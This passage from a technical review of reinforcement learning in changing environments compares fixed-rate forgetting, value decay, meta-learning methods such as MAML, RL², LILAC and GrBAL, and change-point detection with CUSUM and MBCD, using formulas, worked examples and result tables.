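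Both cases support learning after deployment, but neither isolates the effect of forgetting. A 2023 experiment by Abel and colleagues, which Behdin and colleagues cite, comes closer. In an environment that switched between conditions, a learner with a constant step size consistently outperformed one that converged.

### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Keeping the step size constant is the simplest way to track. Suppose an agent estimates some quantity from noisy observations $x$ with the update

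$$V \leftarrow V + \eta\,(x - V)$$

After $n$ updates, a share $(1-\eta)^n$ of the original estimate remains. With $\eta = 0.01$, that is about 37% after 100 updates and 5% after 300. An ordinary average over many observations responds far more slowly. If it already covers 10,000 observations, the next 300 make up only about 3% of it.

The drawback of a constant step size $\eta$ is that the estimate stays noisy. Every new observation moves it a little, even if nothing has changed. If observations vary independently around the true value with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the estimate approaches $\sigma\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$, whereas that of an ordinary average shrinks towards zero.

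| Step size | Old estimate left after 100 updates | Updates until 5% is left | Lasting noise, as a share of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | about 3,000 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 37% | about 300 | 7% |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | about 30 | 23% |

Discounting old data has much the same effect. The agent multiplies the weight of every past observation by a constant such as 0.99 each time a new one arrives, which after a while gives the same estimate as a step size of 0.01. (This is separate from the discount factor $\gamma$, which applies to future rewards.)

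A sliding window instead gives equal weight to the latest observations and none to the rest. A window of 199 observations gives an estimate as noisy as one from a constant step size of 0.01, but its estimate no longer depends on the old conditions 199 observations after a change. The agent must store all 199 observations, though, while a constant step size requires only the current estimate.

Kumar and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that predicts electricity prices and uses a window of this kind. At the end of each month, it trains a new network from scratch on the previous twelve months of data. If the market changed abruptly at the start of a month, the next network would still learn from eleven months of data from before the change and one month from after it. Kumar and colleagues instead criticise the design because it wastes the computation spent on earlier networks and rules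 out any skill that takes more than a year of data to develop.

A constant step size also doesn't guarantee that a reinforcement learning agent will replace outdated estimates. In a table of values, the estimate for a state changes only when the agent trains on data from that state. If the agent stops going there, the old estimate remains indefinitely, however large the step size. A neural network may change the estimate as a side effect of other updates, but not necessarily for the better.

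### Space-sampled Value Decay

In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to remove such leftovers. They consider an agent with a single environment that may change at every time step without notice, so the agent cannot revisit past conditions. Their example is a factory transport system whose carts run on bearings that wear out at different speeds. The factory has no second copy of the system from which to collect data.

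The method works on action values. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning updates these values from the transitions the agent has experienced. Space-sampled Value Decay adds a second update. It picks a state $s'$ at random from the whole state space, whether or not the agent has been there recently, and moves the values of all its actions towards a baseline $b$:

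$$Q(s',a) \leftarrow (1-\phi)\,Q(s',a) + \phi\, b \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $\phi$ is the forgetting rate. New experience keeps correcting the values of states the agent still visits, while the values of other states decay to $b$. In a deep network, an extra loss term trains the outputs for the sampled states towards the right-hand side of this rule. The method does not need change detection or resets. Störck and colleagues adapted it from models of rodent behaviour in which the values of unchosen actions decay.

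They also work out when forgetting is worthwhile. Suppose the last real update to an estimate was $\tau$ steps ago and left an error of $\epsilon$. If the true optimal value can move by at most $\Delta$ per step, the old estimate is now wrong by at most $S = |\epsilon| + \Delta\tau$. Let $D$ be the current error of the baseline, meaning the distance between $b$ and the true value. If the decay acts on the estimate at every step, the error is at most

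$$(1-\phi)^{\tau} S + \big[1-(1-\phi)^{\tau}\big] D$$

This bound is a weighted average of $S$ and $D$, so an extreme value of $\phi$ always minimises it. That value is $\phi = 1$ (complete forgetting) when $S > D$ and $\phi = 0$ (no forgetting) when $S < D$.

With an initial error of 1, drift of 0.01 per step and a baseline error of 5, the old estimate's maximum error after $\tau$ steps, $1 + 0.01\tau$, reaches the baseline error at 400 steps. After 200 steps the old estimate is wrong by at most 3, so the agent should keep it. After 600 steps it could be wrong by 7, so the baseline is the safer guess.

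The bound describes the worst case, but a value that has drifted back and forth may still be close to the old estimate after 600 steps. The agent also rarely knows $D$ or the speed of the drift, so Störck and colleagues set $\phi$ between 0 and 1. An intermediate value gives a worse bound than the right extreme but a better one than the wrong extreme.

They added the decay to two off-policy algorithms, DQN and SAC, and ran each method ten times on six changing environments. In three, a physical property such as motor strength gradually changed. In the others, the correct target switched between two landing pads or two boxes. The table gives the average return over all of training, and returns are comparable only within a row.

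| Environment | DQN or SAC alone | With value decay | With periodic resets | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −147.8 |
| InvertedPendulum | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 860.1 |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 24.1 |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

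Value decay beat both the base algorithm and periodic network resets in all six environments. But plain PPO, which has no special mechanism for forgetting, had the best score of any method in three. PPO is on-policy, so it has no replay buffer to go stale. It failed to learn ChooseBox, and its return on InvertedPendulum dropped sharply late in training. Value decay had an average rank of 2.0 across the six environments and PPO had 2.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

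Some of the improvement over the base algorithms probably has little to do with outdated knowledge. Value decay also helped when Störck and colleagues kept the environments fixed, except in ChooseBox, where it made no difference. In MountainCar every step gives a reward of −1, so no true value can be positive, but plain DQN came to overestimate values enormously. Value decay kept the estimates within a few tens. The zero baseline was also optimistic there, which encouraged the agent to explore states it had not visited recently.

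The experiments only partly match the intended setting, because with two landing pads or two boxes, every second switch brings back an earlier condition. The method also requires a way to sample realistic states. That was feasible for ChooseBox, which has only 2,016 possible configurations, but it is much harder for an agent that takes camera images as input.

### Forgetting in episodic control

An episodic controller chooses actions directly from stored individual experiences, without first distilling them into a value function. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022), in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, simulated one searching for a reward in four 20-by-20 grid mazes. For each square in its memory, the agent kept the latest return it had obtained from each action. When it had no record of a square, it used the record whose code was most similar to that square's.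 Once its memory was full, it overwrote the least recently updated record.

When neighbouring squares had similar codes, an agent that could store records for only 60 to 70% of the squares generally did modestly better than one that could store them all. It used directions from nearby squares, which made its routes more consistent and more direct. When the codes were arbitrary, any limit on memory hurt performance. The benefit also disappeared when the agent deleted records at random instead of deleting the oldest. Deleting the oldest mostly removed records of out-of-the-way squares and kept those of squares near the reward or in narrow passages.

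The reward in these mazes stayed in one place, and only the record of the agent's earlier, less skilled attempts went out of date. The simulation therefore supports forgetting by age but does not test adaptation to a changed environment.

### No single rate suits every change

The main objection to fixed-rate forgetting is that the best rate depends on changes the agent cannot foresee. Suppose a quantity jumps by $J$ and then stays put for $T$ observations. With a small constant step size, the squared error adds up to roughly

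$$\frac{J^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2\,T}{2}$$

The first term is the error from catching up slowly, and the second is the error from noise. Their sum is smallest at $\eta = J/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$. For a jump ten times the size of the noise, the best step size is 0.1 if the next change comes after 10,000 observations and 0.01 if it comes after a million. An agent that gets no warning of changes is unlikely to know either $J$ or $T$.

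Gradual change raises the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues analysed a randomly drifting quantity and found that the best step size falls as the drift slows but does not depend on the agent's memory capacity. Störck and colleagues used forgetting rates of 0.0015 in some of their environments and 0.015 in others, with baselines ranging from −50 to 5. They acknowledge that, without prior knowledge, no single strategy is best for every pattern of drift. Hamadanian and colleagues had earlier met the same problem with online EWC, a method for preventing forgetting, when they could not find one decay rate that worked across their tests.

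A uniform forgetting rate also discards all knowledge equally fast. If one of a robot's joints wears out, the robot's estimates of how that joint responds become inaccurate, but its map of the building is still correct. A rate fast enough to discard the old joint estimates would make the robot keep relearning the map.

One answer is to learn the step size, as the IDBD algorithm does. It gives each weight its own step size, raising it when successive corrections point the same way and lowering it when they tend to cancel out. Sutton and colleagues found that this had a large long-term effect on the Black and White problem, where the agent had to keep tracking, but only a small effect on a comparable problem where it could converge. Widely used optimisers may not provide the same benefit. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Degris and colleagues that Adam and RMSProp were unsuitable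 for adapting step sizes in a simple continual problem.

Learned step sizes also take up memory, which Kumar and colleagues leave out of their analysis. And they adjust in response to past errors. After a long quiet period the step size will be small, so the agent will adapt slowly to an abrupt change until a run of similar errors makes the step size grow. A restart triggered by a change detector could avoid that delay if the detector is quick and seldom wrong.

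## The case for learning in advance how to adapt

An agent that discards old knowledge needs something to fall back on. Störck and colleagues' value decay uses a fixed baseline, which helps only if it is closer to the truth than the old estimate. Meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn, trains the agent on many tasks beforehand to try to give it a better fallback.

Learning in advance how to adapt can help even if no condition ever returns, because the changes can share a structure. *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of adults, who learn to walk on crutches in a few seconds. They have never walked that way before, but they know how their bodies respond. A legged robot may likewise never suffer the same damage twice, but the same mechanics govern how it moves after any damage. A gait that suited an earlier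 broken joint is of little use after new damage, and learning to walk again from scratch would take far too long. The robot should instead remember how to work out, from a few steps, how its legs now respond. Liu and colleagues doubt the value of remembering previous tasks that do not recur, but that doubt does not apply to remembering how to adapt.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) compares a standard agent, which needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game, with a human player, who needed two hours. It attributes the gap largely to the agent's lack of a good prior (what it knows or assumes before seeing any data from the task).

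### Learning a good starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for initial network weights from which a few gradient steps lead to a good policy on a new task. Their algorithm, MAML, has an inner loop that adapts the weights to one task and an outer loop that improves the initial weights.

In the inner loop, the agent uses the shared weights $\theta$ to collect a few trajectories from task $i$. It then takes a gradient step that lowers the loss $L_i$, which is the negative of the expected reward:

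$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop runs the adapted policy on the same task to see how well it does. After repeating this for a batch of tasks, it changes the starting weights so that the adapted policies would have done better:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer loss depends on $\theta$ through the inner update, so the algorithm has to differentiate through a gradient step.

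A toy problem with a single weight $\theta$ shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Let task A have the loss $4.5\,\theta^2$ and task B the loss $0.5\,(\theta-10)^2$, and let the inner step size be $\alpha = 0.1$. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, while MAML minimises the sum of each task's loss after one gradient step on that task.

| Training | Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
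|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 45 | 32.9 |
| MAML | 9 | 365 | 4.1 |

One step takes the weight nine tenths of the way to A's optimum but only one tenth of the way to B's. MAML therefore starts close to B's optimum and relies on the inner step to move the weight toward A's. Before the agent adapts, this starting point is much worse than the ordinary one.

### Learning inside a recurrent network

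Duan and colleagues' method, RL², needs no gradient steps after deployment. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each time step to the next. The network receives the current state of the environment, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. A trial consists of several episodes of one task in a row, and the hidden state carries over between those episodes.

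An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly trains the network's weights to maximise reward over whole trials. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that this objective implicitly teaches the agent to explore, because an agent that quickly identifies its task can earn more reward in the remaining episodes. After training, the weights can stay fixed, and the agent adapts through changes in its hidden state.

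Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown chances of giving a reward. With 10 arms and 100 choices, RL² had an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 choices, RL² did worse than the Gittins index, averaging 438.9 compared with 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate its choices, so the network was capable of the better strategy, but the slow outer training had not produced it.

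### Estimating the hidden conditions

A third approach represents whatever has changed as a hidden variable and estimates its value. In LILAC (Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic), by Xie and colleagues, a vector $z$ represents conditions such as the wind or a robot's payload. It determines the rewards and dynamics for a whole episode, and its value for the next episode is drawn from $p(z^{i+1}|z^i)$. If the agent could observe $z$, it could treat the pair $(s,z)$ as the state of one larger, fixed environment and use a standard algorithm.

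LILAC learns several networks together. An inference network estimates $z$ from a finished episode. A decoder predicts next states and rewards from the state, the action and $z$, which forces $z$ to carry information about the conditions. Another network predicts the next episode's $z$ from earlier ones, and the policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ acts on that prediction. For episode $i$ with trajectory $\tau^i$, the inference network, decoder and predictor are trained to maximise

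$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}, r_t\,|\,s_t, a_t; z^i)\Big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z^i|\tau^i)\,\|\,p(z^i|z^{i-1})\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions within the episode. The second keeps the inferred $z^i$ close to what the previous episode's conditions would suggest.

LILAC can avoid the problem of stale data in a replay buffer because it pairs each old episode it trains on with the $z$ inferred from that episode. The agent can then learn from a transition recorded in a headwind how to run in a headwind, without being misled about calm weather. SAC, the off-policy algorithm that LILAC extends, mixes all episodes together. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it settled on an average behaviour.

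LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than SAC and PPO in four simulated environments, with three runs per method. In one environment, a robot arm had to reach an unseen target that moved around a circle between episodes. LILAC did about equally well whether the target moved 0.2 or 0.8 radians at a time, and it matched SAC when the target stayed still. But the target never left the circle, so after one lap the agent had already faced targets close to every position it would meet later.

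### Do these methods need to know the change points?

Liu and colleagues also apply their objection about known change points to meta-reinforcement learning, citing a later version of Xie and colleagues' paper as an example. The objection covers three uses of a boundary.

Training may require known task boundaries. MAML's inner and outer losses must come from the same task, so the training data has to be grouped by task. This is easy in a simulator, where the engineer sets the conditions, but dividing a log of real experience into tasks can take a lot of work.

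The agent may also need task boundaries after deployment, to know when to clear its memory or return to its starting weights. RL² clears its hidden state between trials. If the environment changes without warning during a trial, the hidden state still reflects the old task. A recurrent network could in principle learn to ignore outdated evidence, but it gets no practice at this in standard training, where each trial contains one fixed task.

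Finally, a method may assume that the environment changes only between episodes. The agent then doesn't need to be told when a change occurs, because it can treat the end of every episode as a possible change point. Pan and colleagues report that practical benchmarks often divide experience into tasks and keep the environment fixed within each one, and that recent work has begun to re-examine the implicit assumptions behind such boundaries.

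The table compares RL² and LILAC with two other methods. The first is an extension of MAML from *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017). The second is GrBAL (Gradient-Based Adaptive Learner), from *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

| Method | Division of the training data | When the agent resets or re-estimates | When changes may happen |
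|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | One task per trial | At the start of each trial | Between trials |
| Al-Shedivat and colleagues | Pairs of consecutive tasks | Before each new task | Between episodes or rounds |
| LILAC | One task per episode | Before each episode | Between episodes |
| GrBAL | Short segments, each assumed to come from one environment | At every time step | At any time step |

The objection fits Al-Shedivat and colleagues' method best. Their inner loop adapts the policy using experience from task $T_i$, and their outer loop scores the adapted policy on the next task, $T_{i+1}$. The agent learns to anticipate the coming change rather than fit the conditions that have just passed. Training requires pairs of consecutive tasks. The agent adapts on a known schedule, and once deployed it computes each new policy from the same starting weights, because training through a chain of successive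 updates proved unstable.

They tested the method on a six-legged robot that gradually lost the use of two legs over seven episodes. Training used 12 of the 15 possible pairs of legs, and testing used the other three. In the first episode the meta-learned policy did worse than the others, as the toy example would suggest. By the sixth and seventh episodes it did much better. An agent that kept training with PPO did no better than one that did not adapt, and sometimes did worse.

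Learning in advance how to adapt helped when data were scarce in Al-Shedivat and colleagues' simulated sumo contest, where the opponent grew stronger from round to round. With three episodes per round, the meta-learned strategies usually raised their win rates within about 100 episodes, while the other agents' win rates often fell. When the researchers allowed up to 90 episodes per round, the agent that kept training with PPO learned to compete with its opponents once it had more than 50. The meta-learned strategy stayed at about the same level however much experience it had, because it always took three gradient steps from the same starting weights.

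LILAC depends less on boundaries. It doesn't need to be told which episodes bring a change, and its result with the motionless target shows that an episode ending without a change does no harm. But it holds $z$ fixed for a whole episode, so if the wind rose halfway through, the agent would act on the wrong estimate until the end. Xie and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to assume that changes happen only between episodes. They suggest updating $z$ during the episode and borrowing methods from change-point detection.

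For GrBAL the objection largely fails. GrBAL learns a model of the robot's dynamics and treats any time step as the possible start of a new task. With $M$ past steps to adapt on and $K$ future steps to predict, its training objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\tau_{t:t+K},\, \theta')\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = u_\psi(\tau_{t-M:t-1},\, \theta)$$

Here $\tau_{a:b}$ is the experience from step $a$ to step $b$, $L$ is the prediction error, and $u_\psi$ is a gradient step with a learned step size. When deployed, the robot adapts its model to the last $M$ steps, plans with it, takes one action, and resets the model's parameters to $\theta$. It repeats this for each action. A related method, ReBAL, replaces the gradient step with a recurrent network.

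GrBAL assumes that each short segment comes from one environment. Segments that span a change violate this assumption, but they are rare because adaptation takes less than a second. $M$ steps after a change, the window of recent data contains nothing from before it. The agent effectively forgets everything it has learned about its current situation at every step, which works because it returns each time to a model trained in advance for quick adaptation.

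In the simulated experiments, each training run took place in a single environment, but the tests included joints and legs that failed partway through a run. GrBAL did better than ordinary learned models, including one that also took gradient steps on recent data but had not been trained to adapt. A real six-legged robot using GrBAL, trained on about 30 minutes of data from each of three surfaces, coped with a missing leg, slopes, a payload and errors in its position readings, none of which had occurred in training. On the three training surfaces, GrBAL did about as well as an ordinary model.

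### Inferring how long the present task has lasted

GrBAL's window has the same length no matter how long ago the last change happened. Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, instead infer the length from the data. Their method, MOCA (meta-learning via online changepoint analysis), keeps a belief $b_t(r)$ about the run length $r$, the number of past observations that belong to the current task. For every possible $r$, it also keeps a copy of the learner adapted only to the last $r$ observations.

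To predict the next label $y_t$ for an input $x_t$, MOCA averages the predictions of all the copies, weighted by its belief in each run length. Once it sees $y_t$, it shifts belief towards the copies that predicted it well:

$$b_t(r\,|\,y_t) \propto p(y_t\,|\,x_t, \eta_r)\; b_t(r)$$

where $\eta_r$ is what the copy for run length $r$ has learned. It then allows for a change before the next observation, which happens with a fixed probability $\lambda$:

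$$b_{t+1}(0) = \lambda, \qquad b_{t+1}(r+1) = (1-\lambda)\, b_t(r\,|\,y_t)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$, so MOCA starts with a 1% belief that the task has just changed, and the other 99% is on a run length of 50. The copy for that run length assigns the next observation a probability density of only 0.001, while the unadapted learner assigns it 0.2. The belief that the task has just changed rises from 1% to 67%. If that copy had assigned 0.1 instead, the belief would have risen only to 2%. MOCA never has to declare a change outright, so one odd observation need not erase everything it has learned about the task.

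Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so researchers can train the learner on a time series without marking where it changes. The method doesn't need these marks after deployment either. It does need more computation as the series gets longer, because the number of copies grows.

In one test, MOCA had to predict points on a sine wave whose height and phase changed at random, unannounced moments. It came close to a learner that was told of every change, and clearly outperformed learners that used sliding windows of 5, 10 and 50 observations. The new heights and phases came from a continuous range, so the exact same wave was unlikely to return. MOCA could still reuse the knowledge that the data form a sine wave, which let it work out each new wave from a handful of points.

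MOCA did less well on a bandit problem in which only some situations revealed that the rewards had changed. It beat the sliding windows when changes were rare, but did no better than they did when changes were frequent. This bandit was the closest Harrison and colleagues came to full reinforcement learning, but an agent's choices in it, unlike a robot's, do not affect the situations it meets next. MOCA also assumes that each new task is drawn independently from one distribution. After a change, it restarts from the learned prior, even if an earlier task has returned.

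The method from Nagabandi and colleagues, which recognised the crawler's old conditions, does keep knowledge of earlier tasks. It maintains a mixture of dynamics models, one for each task inferred so far. At each time step, the algorithm estimates the probability that each task produced the latest data, then updates each model in proportion to that probability. A rule called the Chinese restaurant process always leaves some probability for a task the agent has not met before. When a new task is the most likely explanation for the data, the algorithm adds a model that starts from the meta-learned weights.

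The mixture can return to an old model. It can also keep training a model until it is far from its starting point, which GrBAL cannot do because it resets at every step. The mixture works best if conditions fall into distinct groups that last long enough, or return often enough, to justify separate models. If conditions drifted steadily, the mixture would have to keep adding models or keep updating one model as they changed. Both methods depend on conditions after deployment resembling those in training.

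### A test on unfamiliar conditions

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when that expectation fails. They compared GrBAL and ReBAL with their own agent, MBCD, which checks for statistical signs of a change and keeps a separate model and policy for each set of conditions.

In the first test, a simulated half-cheetah lost the use of a randomly chosen joint, and the choice changed every 100 steps. All the agents had already trained on such failures for 60,000 steps. GrBAL and ReBAL behaved more consistently, but MBCD earned more reward. The half-cheetah has only six joints, so the same failures soon recurred, which favours an agent that stores a model for each. MBCD also chose its actions with trained policies, whereas GrBAL and ReBAL planned with their models at every step. MBCD did worse when it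 planned instead.

In the second comparison, a particle had to find a hidden goal in a maze whose walls and goal could move. For the first 3,000 steps the mazes resembled those in training, and MBCD again did better than GrBAL and ReBAL. Alegre and colleagues think those two had learned a compromise between mazes with quite different structures. The later mazes were unlike any in training. MBCD's performance dipped while it learned the new conditions, but GrBAL and ReBAL did poorly throughout.

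This is good evidence that a learned prior can fail in unfamiliar conditions, though the maze was not an entirely fair test of the two methods. Both assume that the agent knows the reward function and that only the dynamics change, but moving a hidden goal changes the reward, as Alegre and colleagues point out. MBCD also kept training new models during the test, while GrBAL and ReBAL could only make brief adjustments to what they had learned beforehand. Part of MBCD's advantage may therefore come from continued learning, which a meta-learned agent could also do.

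### When the old conditions never return

An agent can adapt to changes that never recur, as long as what it learned about adapting still holds. New conditions can resemble those seen in training. The sine waves in Harrison and colleagues' test were all new, but they came from the range on which the learner had trained. The disabled pairs of legs in Al-Shedivat and colleagues' test were new combinations of familiar parts. The six-legged robot coped with a larger departure from its training, since it had trained only on different surfaces and then lost a leg.

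The learned starting point becomes an obstacle when the change leads away from the training conditions. In the toy problem, suppose a task C appears with the loss $0.5\,(\theta+10)^2$, whose optimum is at −10. From MAML's starting weight of 9, one step reaches only 7.1 and leaves a loss of 146. One step from a neutral start at 0 would leave a loss of 40.5, so here the learned starting point is worse than no preparation. MAML's weight would come within 1 of the optimum after 28 steps in total, but an agent that returns to its starting weight after every three steps would never get closer to the optimum than about 14.

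One-way change such as wear can start within the range of conditions an agent was trained on and later move outside it. If engineers train a robot on joint friction between 1 and 2 units, it may adapt easily as friction rises through that range, even though no level ever recurs. Beyond 2 units it has to extrapolate. A method that models how conditions evolve, as LILAC does, might correctly predict that friction will reach 2.5 next month, but its policy would still have no experience of acting at that level.

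Training on a wider range of conditions postpones the problem, but someone has to predict which conditions to include. Störck and colleagues' factory has no second transport system for collecting data, so its engineers would need a simulator that reproduces wear nobody has yet seen. LILAC avoids a separate training phase by learning from its own stream of experience, but it can learn only from changes that have already happened, so it has little experience to use when the first ones arrive.

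If an agent's model still predicts badly after adapting to recent data, its prior probably no longer fits, and the agent should train for longer or start a new model instead of returning to the same weights. It first has to distinguish a lasting change from a chance run of bad predictions.

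## The case for detecting each change and then responding

An agent that can tell when its environment has changed does not need to forget at a fixed rate. It can learn as if the environment were stationary until it detects a change, and only then decide what to keep. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that detection must come first, because without a sign of change an agent has no clear reason to trust its past experience less.

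An agent can learn from misleading data if it trusts old experience for too long, or throw away useful knowledge if it reacts too readily. A good detector therefore needs a short detection delay (the time between a change and its detection) and few false alarms (detections when nothing has changed).

### The CUSUM test

One surprising observation is weak evidence of a change, because a fixed environment produces some surprises too. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence from many observations. Suppose that observations follow the distribution $p_0$ before the change and $p_1$ after it. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation $x_t$ is

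$$L_t = \log \frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}$$

It is positive if $x_t$ is more likely under the new conditions than under the old. The test keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running sum $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Before the change, $L_t$ is negative on average, so the sum keeps dropping back to zero. After the change, $L_t$ is positive on average and the sum climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long period without a change would push the sum so low that it would take a long time to reach the threshold once a change occurred.

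For example, suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 1. Then $L_t$ is $x_t - 0.5$, and readings of 0.3, −0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 would take the sum to 0, 0, 0.7 and 2.2.

The false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the average time to an alarm when nothing ever changes. Setting $h = |\log \alpha|$ keeps the rate at or below $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$, the expected delay in the worst case is then approximately

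$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D_{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)}$$

The KL divergence in the denominator is the average of $L_t$ after the change, so it is how fast the sum climbs towards the threshold on average. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, as $\alpha$ approaches zero, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls this the first optimality result for the problem. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, not just in the limit.

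For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, $|\log \alpha|$ is about 9.2. If the mean of a normal distribution shifts by $m$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is $m^2/2$.

| Shift in the mean | KL divergence | Delay at 1 false alarm in 10,000 steps | Delay at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | about 18 steps | about 23 steps |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.02 | about 460 steps | about 576 steps |

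A shift one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect, but making false alarms ten times rarer increases the detection delay by only 25%.

These figures assume that both distributions are known, but an agent seldom knows what its environment will change into. If engineers tune the test for a shift of 1 and the mean rises by only 0.2, $L_t$ still averages −0.3 after the change, and the sum keeps falling back to zero. One remedy is to estimate the new distribution from the data for each possible time of change. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this can achieve, in the limit, the same delay as a test designed with the new distribution known. However, it requires storing past observations, whereas CUSUM stores only one number.

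### A model and a policy for each set of conditions

Once an agent detects a change, it can check whether it has seen the new conditions before. RLCD (Reinforcement Learning Context Detection), introduced in 2006, is an early method that does this. Padakandla explains that it keeps separate estimates of the rewards and dynamics for each set of conditions it has identified, called a context. At every step, it scores the contexts by their prediction errors and treats the one with the lowest error as current. If every error exceeds a threshold, it starts a new context. RLCD works only with discrete states and actions, and its tables use a lot of memory. In 2014, Hadoux and colleagues replaced RLCD's error score with a CUSUM statistic.

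MBCD (Model-Based RL Context Detection), from Alegre and colleagues, extends this approach to continuous states and actions. For each context it stores the transitions collected there, a policy, and five neural networks that jointly predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward. Let $z$ be the context the agent believes it is in, $x_t$ the current state and action, and $y_t$ the next state and reward. MBCD keeps a CUSUM statistic for every known context $k$:

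$$W_{k,t} = \max\left(0,\; W_{k,t-1} + \log\frac{p_k(y_t|x_t)}{p_z(y_t|x_t)}\right)$$

Another statistic tests for a context not yet in the library. The agent has no model of such a context, so MBCD assigns it the likelihood of a model whose prediction was off by $\delta$ standard deviations. If the current model's prediction of a single quantity is off by $d$ standard deviations, the statistic changes by $(d^2-\delta^2)/2$. With $\delta = 2$, an error of 4 standard deviations adds 6 and an error of 1 subtracts 1.5, so evidence for a new context builds up only when the current model's errors are persistently large.

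When any statistic passes the threshold, the agent switches to the context whose statistic is highest. If that context is already in the library, the agent resumes its stored model and policy. If it is new, the agent starts a fresh model with an empty data store, but its policy starts as a copy of the previous one. In both cases, the agent deletes the simulated experience it had generated for training, so that it does not train on data from the previous context.

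Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on a simulated half-cheetah that faced headwinds, faulty joints and new target speeds. They set the threshold at 100, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about $10^{-43}$. For the sensor whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, this threshold would delay detection by about 200 steps. The half-cheetah's changes were much easier to detect, and the statistics crossed the threshold within a few steps.

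The main comparison was with MBPO, an algorithm that learns in much the same way but has a single model and policy. When the agents first met each of the first three sets of conditions, MBCD and MBPO performed about equally well. Both performed worse just after a change, MBCD because its new model was untrained and MBPO because it still relied on what it had learned under earlier conditions. From about step 160,000, conditions similar to earlier ones returned, and MBCD became nearly optimal by reusing its stored policies, while MBPO had learned a compromise between the sets of conditions. In another test, the conditions changed every 25 steps after initial training. MBCD performed almost as well as an oracle that had the best policy for every set of conditions and was told of each change immediately.

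MBCD's clearest advantage on the half-cheetah came from keeping old policies for conditions that returned, as it did in the comparison with GrBAL and ReBAL. Under new conditions, detecting the change and starting another model was little better than continuing to train one model.

CUSUM's guarantees also apply only loosely to MBCD, because MBCD has to estimate its distributions from data. In each new context, it therefore starts checking for changes only after a warm-up period, once its five networks make similar predictions. Alegre and colleagues consider some warm-up unavoidable, since any method would fail if an adversary could change the environment arbitrarily fast.

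### Recognising old conditions and choosing what to reuse

Pan and colleagues distinguish methods that detect a change in the environment from methods that identify which task the agent faces. Identifying a task is difficult because an agent's data depend on both its policy and its environment. A robot that limps across a floor will record different data than if it runs across the same floor. In *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024) therefore have the agent rerun an old task's policy before comparing the new data with the stored data. Each time the agent tries the wrong policy, it is likely to lose some reward.

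A policy that is still learning also changes the data, which a detector can mistake for a change in the environment. Dick and colleagues' method, SWOKS, waits 50,000 steps after a detection before testing again. MBCD is less exposed to this problem because it checks predictions of what follows a given state and action, whichever policy chose the action. But Dick and colleagues note that MBCD's networks can take a lot of computation to train. *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (Erden, Gasmi and Faltings, 2025) instead uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, to recognise new environments and match returning ones.

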